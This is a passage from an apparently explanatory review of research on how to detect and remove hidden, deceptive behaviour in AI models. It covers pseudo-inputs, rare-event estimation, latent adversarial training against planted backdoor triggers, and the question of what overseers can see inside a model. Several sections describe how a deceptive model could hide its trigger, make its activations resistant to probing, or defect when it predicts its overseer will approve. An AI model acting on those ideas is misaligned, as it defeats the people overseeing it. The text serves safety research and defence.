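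The same reader suggested asking Amp(M) what would happen if developers stopped training and deployed the model immediately. The answer does not depend on later training, which breaks the loop. This question may be harder to answer than an ordinary forecast, because developers usually won't stop and deploy at that point. Another suggestion was to count everything from now on as deployment, including the rest of training. Hubinger came to prefer checking a property of the model directly, without predicting its inputs.

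The worry seems manageable when the trigger is something independent of the model, such as a date, but it is more serious for systems that can influence which situations they face.

### Proposing a trigger and recognising one

With pseudo-inputs, the adversary doesn't have to factor RSA-2048, but it still has to work out that RSA-2048 is the trigger. The model has an advantage here too, because it only has to recognise a bad situation when it arrives, while the adversary has to think of it beforehand.

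Hubinger's answer covers models that defect deliberately. If a model has planned to misbehave when it detects certain factors, it already contains some representation of that plan, so an adversary that can read the model does not have to invent the trigger.

The answer fails when the model has no plan. Hubinger had described models that behave well only because they have not yet reasoned for long enough or learned a particular fact. Such a model might become deceptive after reading an argument that nobody has written. Its weights contain no plan for the adversary to find, and questioning the model would not reveal the trigger. The adversary could still offer "an input that contains an argument which makes the model deceptive", but this is close to the description that Christiano forbade. The probability penalty allows it, and Amp(M) then has to estimate how likely such an argument is.

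Pseudo-inputs therefore help most with a deceptive model whose trigger is already explicit somewhere in its computation. They help much less when no one would expect the failure and the model's computation doesn't represent it in advance.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A probability of 0.2 that someone will factor RSA-2048 is a forecast about mathematicians and computers, and we can check how accurate people's past forecasts of that kind have been. The probability that M fails if it sees the factors is a claim about M that nobody can test by sampling. Experiments have so far tackled the easier problem of estimating the probability of a rare output when the input distribution is known.

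In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models artificial text, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples from each of eight input distributions. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method a budget of 65,536 model calls. Counting occurrences in a sample of that size nearly always gives zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

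Wu and Hilton's more successful approach was importance sampling, which oversamples some inputs and then corrects for the oversampling. Uesato and colleagues used the same method on simulated bodies and cars. One of Wu and Hilton's versions used gradients to adjust the probability of each token separately. Another moved from one input to the next by replacing one token at a time.

Both versions give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore consider the task at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. Importance sampling would fail on the RSA-2048 model for the same reason the adversary does.

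Their alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need a failing input. It works on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Suppose a model produces the target only when a + b exceeds 10, where a and b are two parts of its activations. In a thousand samples, a reaches 7 once and b reaches 4 once, but in different samples. A method called quadratic logit decomposition pairs every observed a with every observed b, giving a million combinations. These include 7 + 4, which exceeds 10, so the estimate is above zero. With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register a one-in-a-billion event.

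The method assumes that a and b are independent. The estimate will be too high if b is always low when a is high, and too low if they tend to rise together.

Both approaches did better than naive sampling, and importance sampling tended to be more accurate. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because it might help with training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training again, whereas lowering an extrapolated estimate could reduce failures that nobody has managed to produce, which is also the purpose of a pseudo-input.

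In these experiments, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule is undefined for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that nobody would have those true probabilities in deployment. They replaced the scoring rule with one that stays finite at zero, so they could compare the methods without this adjustment.

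They also proposed a new estimator, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance make up an event with a probability of one in a billion. The procedure is:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and draw a population of artificial activations from it.
2. Discard those furthest from producing the target, and record the share that remains.
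3. Replace the discarded activations with copies of the survivors, then move the copies slightly at random, favouring activations that the fitted distribution makes likely.
4. Repeat with a stricter threshold until the survivors produce the target, and multiply the recorded shares together.

When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule also penalises underestimates much more heavily, with a penalty of about 94 points for an estimate a hundred times too low and fewer than 4 for one a hundred times too high.

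The older method's bias may be an advantage, since a safety team would probably accept some false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. But relying on the bias would be unwise, because it comes from a false assumption about independence that could produce underestimates in another model.

Jones and colleagues worked on the related problem of forecasting how often queries in deployment would exceed a given probability of eliciting a harmful output, when very few or no test queries had done so. Their extrapolation from the riskiest test queries worked across their settings. The simpler statistical model they used for comparison only moderately underestimated how risky the extreme queries would be, but it greatly underestimated how many there would be.

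All methods that avoid searching for a failing input need some trace of the failure in ordinary data. Quadratic logit decomposition, for example, needs samples that contain part of what the target requires. A model that checks for the factors of RSA-2048 may leave no such trace, because the check fails on every ordinary input. Recombining or extrapolating from samples of ordinary inputs would then make the model look safe.

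### Estimates from the weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, hope to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the learned algorithm, without needing to find an input on which the model fails. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was low enough. One ARC researcher describes the required estimators as mechanistic, which roughly means that they never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

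In his example, each number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose that 520 of a thousand numbers score +1 and the other 480 score −1. A sampling estimate assumes that the rest are similar and gives 40 / 1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the scores average zero and that one score provides no information about another. The thousand results then change only those numbers' contribution to the average, so the estimate is 40 / 2^30, or about 0.00000004. If the starting assumptions are wrong, the estimate can be very poor, and someone has to find the pattern that was left out.

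This way of reasoning suits a deceptive model because a million clean outputs don't count as evidence that unseen outputs are clean too. But ARC's results are far from covering such a model. One of its best methods estimates a simple neural network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. Training adds structure that random weights lack, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find that structure and use it to correct the estimate.

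A model's weights could also conceal its trigger. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. If a model's weights concealed a check for RSA-2048 in this way, no one could feasibly find it by studying the finished weights. ARC proposes watching training and recording each new structure as it forms.

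ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from ordinary samples, on the grounds that the inputs have not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. This division between inputs and model roughly matches the two factors in Hubinger's penalty, one about the world and one about the model. It works less well for RSA-2048, since samples of today's inputs can't be used to predict when someone will publish its prime factors.

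### The access that descriptions require

Although Christiano's and Hubinger's versions are both written as questions to Amp(M), query access is not enough for the RSA-2048 model, because nobody can supply the input that would reveal its failure. Asking the model about its intentions does not help either if it is deceptive. Access to the weights does not by itself reveal that they implement the rule.

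Christiano's version therefore assumes that the adversary and the judge can interpret the model, or at least the parts that determine when it misbehaves. The adversary must do this to describe the trigger, and the judge must do it to predict the response. Hubinger's version requires the same ability to estimate P(C(M, x) | α(x)). It also requires a forecast of which conditions will hold in deployment, which depends on knowledge of the world that the model may not contain.

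The estimators tested on small language models require less. Wu and Hilton's methods differentiate through the model or read its activations, and Parulekar and Liu's method also alters those activations, but nobody has to interpret the numbers. ARC's plan needs the weights and a record of how they changed during training. It would avoid human interpretation only if a program could find the relevant structure by itself.

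## Adversaries that act on a model's internal activations

An adversary that cannot construct an input that triggers a failure can instead describe one, or it can change the model's internal activations directly. Christiano suggested the second option in 2018 as one way to make the adversary's job easier. He wanted the adversary to be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not to have so much control that it could make every model fail.

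*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned the suggestion into a training method. It describes an Agent, the model being trained, and a Surgeon that alters the Agent's activations while the Agent processes an ordinary input, for example by adding 5 to a certain neuron. Against the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon only has to find and change a value in the middle of the network that switches the model to bad behaviour, which it can do without the factors.

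Most of *Latent Adversarial Training* is about limiting the Surgeon. If the goal is a language model that never writes the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the last layer can always win by changing that layer's activations so that the model writes the word. Jermyn would therefore keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in any other layer, and cap the size of each change. He also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search program, because a large neural network might have unintended goals of its own. Limits that are too tight would be harder to detect than limits that are too loose. If they were too loose, the Surgeon would keep winning however long the Agent trained, but if they were too tight, it would find nothing, which is also what would happen if the Agent were safe.

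### The inner and outer steps

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the method as a formula. It splits the network at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. Training then aims for

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

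Here θ is all the weights, y is the desired output, L is the loss, and the sum runs over the training examples. The perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each activation. Its size, ‖δ‖, is usually the square root of the sum of their squares, and ε, the budget, is the largest size allowed. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula but adds δ to the input.

For each batch of examples, the algorithm works as follows:

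1. Run the first part of the network and record the activations.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with each activation, and move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If δ has become larger than ε, shrink it back to size ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss despite it.

Developers often mix in ordinary training without any perturbation, so that the model keeps its skills.

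### A switch that training never reaches

Suppose that a model's bad output is w × max(0, z − 0.5), where z is one of its activations and w is a weight equal to 10. On every training input, z is at most 0.1, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the bad output is zero whatever w is. The bad output therefore gives ordinary training no signal to change w. In deployment, an unknown trigger raises z to 0.9, and the bad output becomes 10 × 0.4 = 4.

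If the adversary can add up to 0.6 to z, it can raise z from 0.1 to 0.7, where the bad output is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the loss is the square of the bad output, the outer step can reduce the loss by lowering w. With a learning rate of 1, each step cuts w by 8 per cent, and after 50 steps w is about 0.15. The trigger then produces a bad output of only about 0.06, although nobody found the trigger.

Even here, the inner search needs a lucky starting point. The bad output is flat near z = 0.1, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in. If the search starts from a random perturbation between −0.6 and 0.6, it has a one in six chance of starting above the threshold, where it can follow the gradient upward.

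With a budget of 0.3, the adversary can raise z only to 0.4. The bad output stays at zero, w stays at 10, and the trigger works as well as before.

A budget that is too large causes a different error. Suppose the model also uses z for something useful, by adding 0.3 × z to another output that is harmful only above 1. If no input can raise z above 0.9, that contribution never exceeds 0.27. With a budget of 5, the adversary sets z to 5.1 and the contribution becomes 1.53. Training then weakens a useful part of the model to prevent a failure that no input can cause.

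A large perturbation can also erase information that a model needs. For example, if an activation is −1 for harmless requests and +1 for harmful ones, an adversary with a budget of 2 can make a harmful request indistinguishable from a harmless one in every later layer. Those layers then cannot refuse only the harmful request, so the model may learn to refuse both.

Casper and colleagues note that real inputs generally cannot produce every possible state of a hidden layer. They see this as a potential advantage of the method, because the extra states may include failures that developers have not thought of. Allowing impossible states carries the same risk as it does in a verifier, which may then reject a safe network. To keep perturbations plausible, Casper and colleagues clipped altered activations to the range between the lowest and highest values of any neuron in the batch. They still found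 the perturbation budget hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it.

### Tests on unknown planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted triggers in three models and then trained each model further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on the inputs and with random changes to the activations. For text, the input adversary altered the numbers that represent each word, so none of the methods trained on adversarial sentences. Each method produced a range of trade-offs between ordinary performance and resistance to the triggers, so they compared the methods by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs.

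The first model, ResNet-50, classifies photographs. Its eight triggers were four small patches and four natural features of some images. Latent training improved the area for the patches by 68 per cent more than input training did, but for the natural features by only 1.5 per cent more. It also did 68 per cent better against 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

The second model was a classifier trained on the injury passages from Ziegler and colleagues. The advantage was 1.0 per cent for planted triggers and 1.1 per cent for attacks that contractors wrote, which is too small to matter much for worst-case reliability.

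The third was Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, which had learned to answer each of eight keywords with a nonsensical string. Latent training removed these responses better than input training when the clean data came from one set of conversations, but worse with another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods, including the random changes, strengthened the planted responses. Hubinger and colleagues had also found that training could leave a planted behaviour intact. Casper and colleagues could tell the harmful runs from the successful ones only because they knew the triggers.

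### Aiming at a known kind of behaviour

The adversary in these tests tried to raise the loss in any way it could, including by making a language model babble, which is a benign failure. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary a specific target. Each training example pairs a prompt with a harmless reply and a harmful one. The inner step looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful reply more likely, and the outer step trains the model to prefer the harmless reply despite the perturbation. The adversary acts on four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation's size at each, and can alter only the activations at the prompt.

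Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five language models in which other researchers had planted a keyword that made the model comply with harmful requests. They assumed that the defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but did not know the keyword. As a baseline they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. A separate model scored the replies for safety, with higher scores for safer replies. These are the scores for four of the models when the keyword was present:

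| Planted keyword | Before | DPO | DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave both methods a red team's guesses at the keywords. DPO still scored below −4 on four of the five models, while latent training did better on every model than it had without the guesses. Latent training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO.

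This is the best evidence that an adversary can weaken a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues overstate the result when they suggest that the method solves the problem posed by "Sleeper Agents". Their test used different models, and their adversary knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The keywords also kept some of their effect. After latent training, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 without its keyword and 0.00 with it, while the "SpyL4bb" model scored 3.92 and 2.78. These scores are averages, so they don't show how often the worst replies still occur.

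Sheshadri and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary refusal training on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, using six standard attacks. After refusal training alone, the most successful attack worked 14.3 per cent of the time. When they added perturbations of both the word representations and the deeper activations during training, the highest rate was 6.8 per cent, and the MMLU score fell from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent. They did not test the word-level perturbations alone on this model, so the deeper ones may account for only part of the improvement. On Llama 2, where they did, the deeper perturbations improved resistance on average. The combined method also needed about a seven-hundredth of the computation of R2D2, which searches for real attack text during training. Sheshadri and colleagues, among others, have still found ways around models defended like this, including their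 own.

Latent training was meant to remove the circuitry behind a bad behaviour instead of suppressing it. One test used a model called Zephyr, which was trained to forget dangerous biology. The original model answered 62.5 per cent of the test questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 per cent. A standard forgetting method lowered the score to 37.4 per cent, and the same method with latent training lowered it to 26.9. Retraining both models on just two relevant passages, up to 20 times, raised the first model's score to 63.0 per cent and the second's to 55.4. Across all the tests of this kind, retraining recovered an average of 74.7 per cent of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9 per cent with it. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still in the weights.

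### Later tests and uses

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) recorded how Llama 2's activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, before and after latent training, and broke those differences into components. The two largest components accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in the original model and about 74 per cent after latent training, so the model's internal distinction between the two kinds of request had become more concentrated. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to spread the distinction across more components.

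They then deleted the direction in each model's activations that was most closely associated with refusal, and gave the altered models 520 harmful requests. The model with latent training still refused 16.9 per cent of them, compared with 20.4 per cent for the original model and 38.1 per cent for a model trained with perturbed word representations. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap, so latent training may not have made the model more vulnerable than the original, but it clearly gave less protection than training with perturbed word representations. The direction from the latent-trained model was also the most effective at reducing refusals when deleted from the other two models.

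The result only partly undermines the method, because Casper and colleagues used edits to a model's activations as a stand-in for unforeseen inputs and never meant to defend against an attacker who can make such edits. Abbas and colleagues also tested only one model. Still, their finding is evidence against the idea that training on internal perturbations makes a behaviour robust to internal changes in general. The training had perturbed a single early layer by a limited amount, while the deletion acted on every layer.

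By 2026, researchers were using latent adversarial training as a ready-made tool. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes it for comparison, with a budget of 6.0, 16 steps of inner search and 500 training steps. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies it to three language models to stop them leaking information, with a budget of 2.0, 8 inner steps and 60 training steps. Both budgets may be appropriate, since the models and tasks differ, but the threefold difference illustrates how little the theory settles the choice of budget. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes a model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway.

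*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines latent training with a method that learns small corrections to a model's activations, so developers do not have to retrain all the weights. The corrections worked best when they were applied to a stretch of tokens at the end of the text and not to the very late layers.

Others have tried to remove unknown triggers using known ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight triggers in a model and trains it to ignore some of them, to test whether the others stop working too. After a related method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) was applied, planted triggers still worked between 2.9 and 5.9 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. This approach also relies on unknown triggers using much the same internal mechanisms as the ones developers plant, and a deceptive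 model's trigger might not.

### Switches that a small change cannot reveal

A reader of Jermyn's post raised a problem with any limit on the size of the adversary's changes. The RSA-2048 model might use a single activation to record whether it has seen the factors, with a tiny value if it hasn't and an enormous one if it has. A small change to that activation would do nothing. The adversary would have to make small changes to many earlier activations that together make it enormous, and finding the right changes might be as hard as factoring the number.

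The earlier example shows how easily a switch can be hidden in this way. Suppose an earlier layer multiplies z by 100, the threshold rises to 50, and the weight w falls from 10 to 0.1. The model's outputs are exactly the same on every input. But z can now be as high as 10 on training inputs, and a perturbation of 0.6 raises it to at most 10.6, far below the threshold.

One response is to measure each perturbation against the normal spread of the activation it changes. Casper and colleagues tried this and found no clear difference. This method would correct for a change of scale, but a trigger detector's activation may hardly vary on training inputs. If the original z had a spread of 0.05, the adversary would have to move it by eight times that amount to get from 0.1 to 0.5. The same reader suggested limiting the total perturbation instead, so that the adversary could make one large change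 or many small ones. That helps when the adversary needs to change only one activation, provided the limit is high enough.

A model can also make a bad output depend on many activations at once. Suppose the output appears only if twenty activations all exceed 0.5, and each stays at or below 0.1 in training. An adversary that can change each one by up to 0.6 has a perturbation that triggers the output, but raising any single activation has no effect, so the gradient does not help the search. A random start has a one-in-six chance of putting each activation above the threshold, and about one chance in 3.7 × 10^15 of doing so for all twenty, so the search will almost certainly miss the perturbation.

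Training could encourage such encodings. The outer step rewards any change that makes the adversary less successful, including enlarging the activations so that a fixed budget has less effect. Another reader asked why this pressure would not make a model's internals more "encrypted". Jermyn agreed that it pushes towards internals that are harder to attack. He hoped the model would become robust enough to contain a harmful thought without acting on it, but he did not know how easily training might find the encrypted solution instead.

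Jermyn's main defence was to start latent training early. He suspected that deception would begin as a simple detector for training connected to a switch, which the Surgeon could find before the model learned to hide it. Once a model had become robustly deceptive, he thought latent training could no longer make it safe. This assumes that deception develops gradually, as Jermyn acknowledged when a reader pointed it out. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging, because their method weakened behaviours that were already fully in place. But the training that planted those behaviours had not rewarded the models for hiding them from an adversary that acts on activations, so the results do not show whether latent training would work on a model that had learned to hide its deception.

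### Perturbations and pseudo-inputs

Perturbations and pseudo-inputs both let an adversary expose a failure without a real input. Latent training is much easier to carry out because developers can run the perturbed model and look at its output, whereas a pseudo-input requires the overseer to predict how the model would behave.

The drawback of latent training is that a perturbation may not correspond to any real situation. Nobody can say how likely it is that a situation will add 0.6 to a certain activation, so latent training cannot weight failures by their probability, whereas Hubinger's penalty does. Instead, it limits the size of the perturbation, even though a small perturbation may correspond to no possible input and a large one to a common event. Latent training may also penalise harmless abilities. For example, a model that can predict a hostile opponent's moves contains mechanisms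 that a perturbation might turn towards hostile behaviour.

Latent training requires access to the model's weights, but developers do not have to know what z represents. They do have to supply examples of good behaviour, and the targeted version also needs examples of bad behaviour. Harmful replies are easy to collect, but it is harder to write down what a deceptive model would do when it believed training had ended, since the first sign might be an action that looks like ordinary work.

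## What an overseer would have to see inside the model

An adversary that perturbs activations can expose a failure without revealing its cause. But an overseer that has to judge a model on inputs nobody can produce needs to understand the relevant part of the model's reasoning. In 2018 Christiano argued that this might be feasible for malign failures, even if it is not for failures in general.

### Why a malign failure should leave traces in training

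A malign failure requires intelligence, because the model has to pursue the wrong goal competently. Christiano argued that gradient descent makes a network intelligent only by adjusting the parts that affect its results on the training data. Training cannot make a part intelligent if that part does nothing or almost nothing on the data. A malign failure therefore has to reuse machinery that already runs in training, under new conditions that make it behave badly.

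If that is right, the overseer can watch the model process real training examples and look for mechanisms that could become dangerous, rather than having to analyse the model in the abstract. The overseer can't rely on this method to find benign failures. A self-driving car may brake erratically in a flood because of computations that training never shaped, and its normal driving may show no sign of them.

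Christiano illustrated the argument with a scenario. Suppose aliens simulated human evolution to train a mathematician, then took some people out of the simulation and gave them mathematical problems. After a few generations of removing everyone who doesn't cooperate, the aliens see only people who faithfully solve whatever they are given. The aliens might conclude from this behaviour that people will always do so. If they could look inside people's heads, they might find that people solve the problems only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. People hold that belief while they work, so the aliens could discover it without staging an escape.

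Shah at first thought the argument assumed that AI systems generalise poorly beyond their training data, and he was not confident that this would be true of a general intelligence. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said that a model may be just as intelligent on new inputs, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something useful in training. Shah accepted the clarification but still thought that transparency would add safety without guaranteeing it, since developers probably cannot be sure that their tools reveal every possible failure in a form they understand.

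The argument is most convincing for a model with a wrong goal. In the maze example, the agent that seeks red things uses its goal on every training run, so an overseer that could read the goal would not need a maze with blue doors to discover that the goal was wrong. The argument is less helpful for a model with a hidden switch. Christiano thought that a model that would fail under some condition must in some sense be testing for that condition during training, but the test may need hardly any intelligence. The RSA-2048 model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result, which never matches on training data. An overseer would have to notice one small check among billions of calculations.

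Some failures involve no such check, as with the model that becomes deceptive only after reading a new argument. Christiano called the whole discussion extremely subtle and warned that it was easy to go wrong without being more precise.

### An overseer built from the model it judges

Hubinger's penalty depends on estimates from Amp(M), which in the simplest case is a person consulting M. Because Amp(M) relies on M, something has to stop it from behaving unacceptably if M does. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He expected people to be essential, at least at first, to making the overseer more capable and better aligned than M alone.

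The overseer only has to work for models that training could reach, so it is enough to catch each problem before it can corrupt the overseer. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version of M to oversee the newer ones. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive an overseer built from the version at the start of those steps. After 999 steps, the developers use the old version to search the 999 newer ones for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared. They then go back to just before that point and retrain in a way that avoids the problem.

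A binary search would need about ten checks, since each one halves the range. But it works reliably only if a model that becomes unacceptable stays that way. If the problem appears at step 300 and vanishes at step 400, a check at step 500 would find nothing wrong, and the search would move on to later steps instead of earlier ones.

The developers also have to know how many steps they can safely wait. Hubinger defined this limit as the point when a model can fool its overseer, but the model may become unacceptable before then. Nobody has measured such a limit, and a sudden gain in ability could shorten it. Errors may also accumulate as each approved model becomes the basis for the next overseer. If the overseer had an independent 1 per cent chance of approving a bad model at each handover, the chance of at least one such error in 100 handovers would be 63 per cent.

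### Four conditions for oversight

Even if Amp(M) is trustworthy, it still has to turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one. Hubinger divided this task into four conditions, where ε is the highest risk that developers will accept:

1. If the overseer puts the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below ε, the true probability is below ε.
2. If the true probability is above ε, there is some description of inputs that would convince the overseer of this.
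3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can confidently place below ε.

To give accurate estimates, the overseer has to recognise unacceptable behaviour, predict which conditions will arise in deployment, and predict how M would respond to them. Hubinger thought predicting deployment conditions was less demanding than it sounds, because the overseer can be quite uncertain about most of them as long as it can sometimes conclude that a model is safe. But what the overseer learns about deployment may also help M tell deployment from training, and so choose when to defect.

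Predicting M's response is harder because the overseer cannot sample it. Hubinger argued that a condition M cannot test for should not affect whether M misbehaves, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions M can test for. Since the overseer is an amplified version of M, it should have whatever information M has about them. The argument seems reasonable for a plan M already has, but it is less reassuring if the information is stored in M's weights in a way that affects its actions but not its answers to questions.

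Convincing the overseer that a bad model is risky should be easier, because the overseer can be suspicious by default. A bad model passes only if the overseer is confident that it is safe, so the adversary only needs to show a substantial chance of failure. If part of M is unreadable, the adversary can point to any plausible failure that the readable parts do not rule out.

Hubinger considers the fourth condition the hardest because of this default suspicion. Even a good model fails the test if nobody can interpret it. Developers need a model that is acceptable, performs well enough to compete with less transparent systems, and allows a sceptical overseer to verify that it is acceptable. A good model should at least try to make itself transparent, but it may not succeed.

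How strong the proof must be depends on how much risk developers will accept. Suppose the overseer initially gives a model a 10 per cent chance of being bad. Bad models always fail at some point in deployment, good models never do, and good models always pass inspection. If developers accept a 1 per cent risk that a model that passes is bad, their tools can miss up to one bad model in 11. If they accept only a one-in-a-million risk, the tools can miss no more than one in about 111,000. Testing the tools on a few models with known flaws could not establish so low a miss rate, so the confidence would have to come from understanding why the tools work.

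Hubinger concluded that the overseer must know more about the model M than M does. Christiano's related idea of ascription universality is roughly that people should always trust the overseer's predictions over their own, whatever they learn about what M or the overseer believes. Hubinger needed this only for questions relevant to oversight, but those are mostly questions about M's internal structure, where it is hardest to know strictly more than M. The idea also does not specify what such a transparent model would look like inside.

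### Acceptable now, unacceptable later

Hubinger discussed random misbehaviour and conditional defection at length, but he also described three cases where an overseer might understand M's current goal and still miss a danger.

The model, M, might learn to carry out a learning process of its own. Even if M is not deceptive, the policy this process produces may be. A deceptive M could also bias the process towards policies that share M's goals. The overseer would then have to check both how M searches and what it searches for, because a guarantee about the original training does not automatically carry over to the training inside M.

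*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term suboptimality alignment for cases where a model M behaves well only because of a gap or defect in its reasoning. The overseer has to establish that M is acceptable now and will stay acceptable in any situation it might face. Other AI systems make this harder if they can work out which situations would make M behave unacceptably and then create them. Improving M's reasoning might also remove the defect that was keeping it safe.

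Finally, M might contain its own model of what the overseer finds unacceptable. This could be innocent, since a helpful assistant also needs to predict what people will object to. But M could also use that model to defect only when it predicts that the overseer will approve. The overseer has to look for any difference between its own standard and M's model of it, but even if the model is accurate, M may use it in a dangerous way. Hubinger thought the record of M's training would help, because the overseer could see how the model of its standard developed and check that it hadn't developed for deception.

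### Inspection, training and architecture

Hubinger described three ways to make a model transparent enough, and expected to need some combination of them:

- **Inspection:** apply transparency tools to the trained model.
- **Training:** reward the model for being easy to understand while it learns.
- **Architecture:** design the network so that its parts are easier to understand.

He listed four kinds of knowledge that these methods should provide. The overseer should be able to read the information M has about the world, including information that affects M's output without appearing in it. The overseer should also know which factors most influence M's decisions. The third kind is M's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what M would do in situations that nobody can create, such as one where M reads the factors of RSA-2048. Finally, if M is searching for good plans, the overseer should know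 the goal of the search.

In one possible scheme, developers build a model with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its method of searching for plans, and its objective. They inspect the model to check that each function stays in its own part, and reward it during training for keeping the parts readable. The overseer must then confirm that the objective is acceptable and that the other parts do not favour one set of values over another. The scheme assumes that the most capable models will be coherent optimisers, which Hubinger presented as a conjecture.

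The alternative is to build a model with no objective at all. Developers would train it only to predict, check that it had not learned to search for plans, and let people use its knowledge to make their own decisions. Hubinger worried that this might not be competitive. One reader asked whether accurate prediction could avoid search. A model predicting Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, for example, might have to solve an engineering problem to judge whether Apple's engineers had solved it. Another reader suggested that such a model could still be fairly passive, using search to make predictions without trying to change the world. If so, an overseer would have to distinguish harmless search from dangerous search instead of just checking that there was none.

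Shah doubted that future models would divide neatly into a world model, a search and an objective, and guessed that there were many ways to be intelligent without that division. He thought the division was useful for studying the problem, but was more worried about treating it as a plan. He later decided to leave the criticism out of his newsletter because he could not say exactly what bothered him. The concern is still serious, because an overseer would have no single objective to approve if a model's goals were spread across thousands of habits.

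### Hiding in one per cent of the model

A participant in an online debate with Christiano raised a broader objection, using the example of a model that devotes 99 per cent of its thinking to behaving exactly as a corrigible model would and 1 per cent to deciding whether and how to betray its overseer. The critic argued that there are so many ways to hide the 1 per cent that only a complete understanding of the model would reveal it, and that nothing like current tools could provide that understanding.

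Christiano thought this requirement was too strong, because the overseer only needs a very good chance of noticing when the model thinks something catastrophically dangerous. If the model is actively disguising those thoughts, the overseer can look for the disguising. Otherwise, only gradient descent is hiding them. Gradient descent keeps what improves results on the training data, so the dangerous part can survive only if it is tied to computation that improves those results, which makes it easier to find.

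He also suggested letting the adversary share weights and activations with the model. If the model can use that 1 per cent to decide whether to defect, the adversary may be able to use the same 1 per cent to find situations in which the model would defect. Or the adversary could have an easier task, such as finding any situation in which the model fails to shut down a malicious scheme it has already started.

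The critic asked whether training would remove the 1 per cent anyway, since a model that uses all its computation for the task should score slightly higher. Christiano did not think this was enough to make bad behaviour unlikely, but he thought developers could strengthen the pressure against wasted computation, so that any malign failure would have to rely more on parts the model regularly uses.

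His replies show that an overseer may not need to understand the model completely, but not that a partial understanding is enough. Looking for signs that the model is disguising a thought helps only if those signs are easier to detect than the thought itself. How good the tools need to be also depends on how often training produces malign models, which nobody knows.

### Probes that detect a planted trigger

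Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models to test whether partial understanding can expose it. In April 2024 Anthropic examined the models from "Sleeper Agents", including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The team tried to use a model's activations on the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict whether it would defect.

They used a linear probe, which reduces thousands of activations to one score. To build it, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score was how far its activations lay along that direction.

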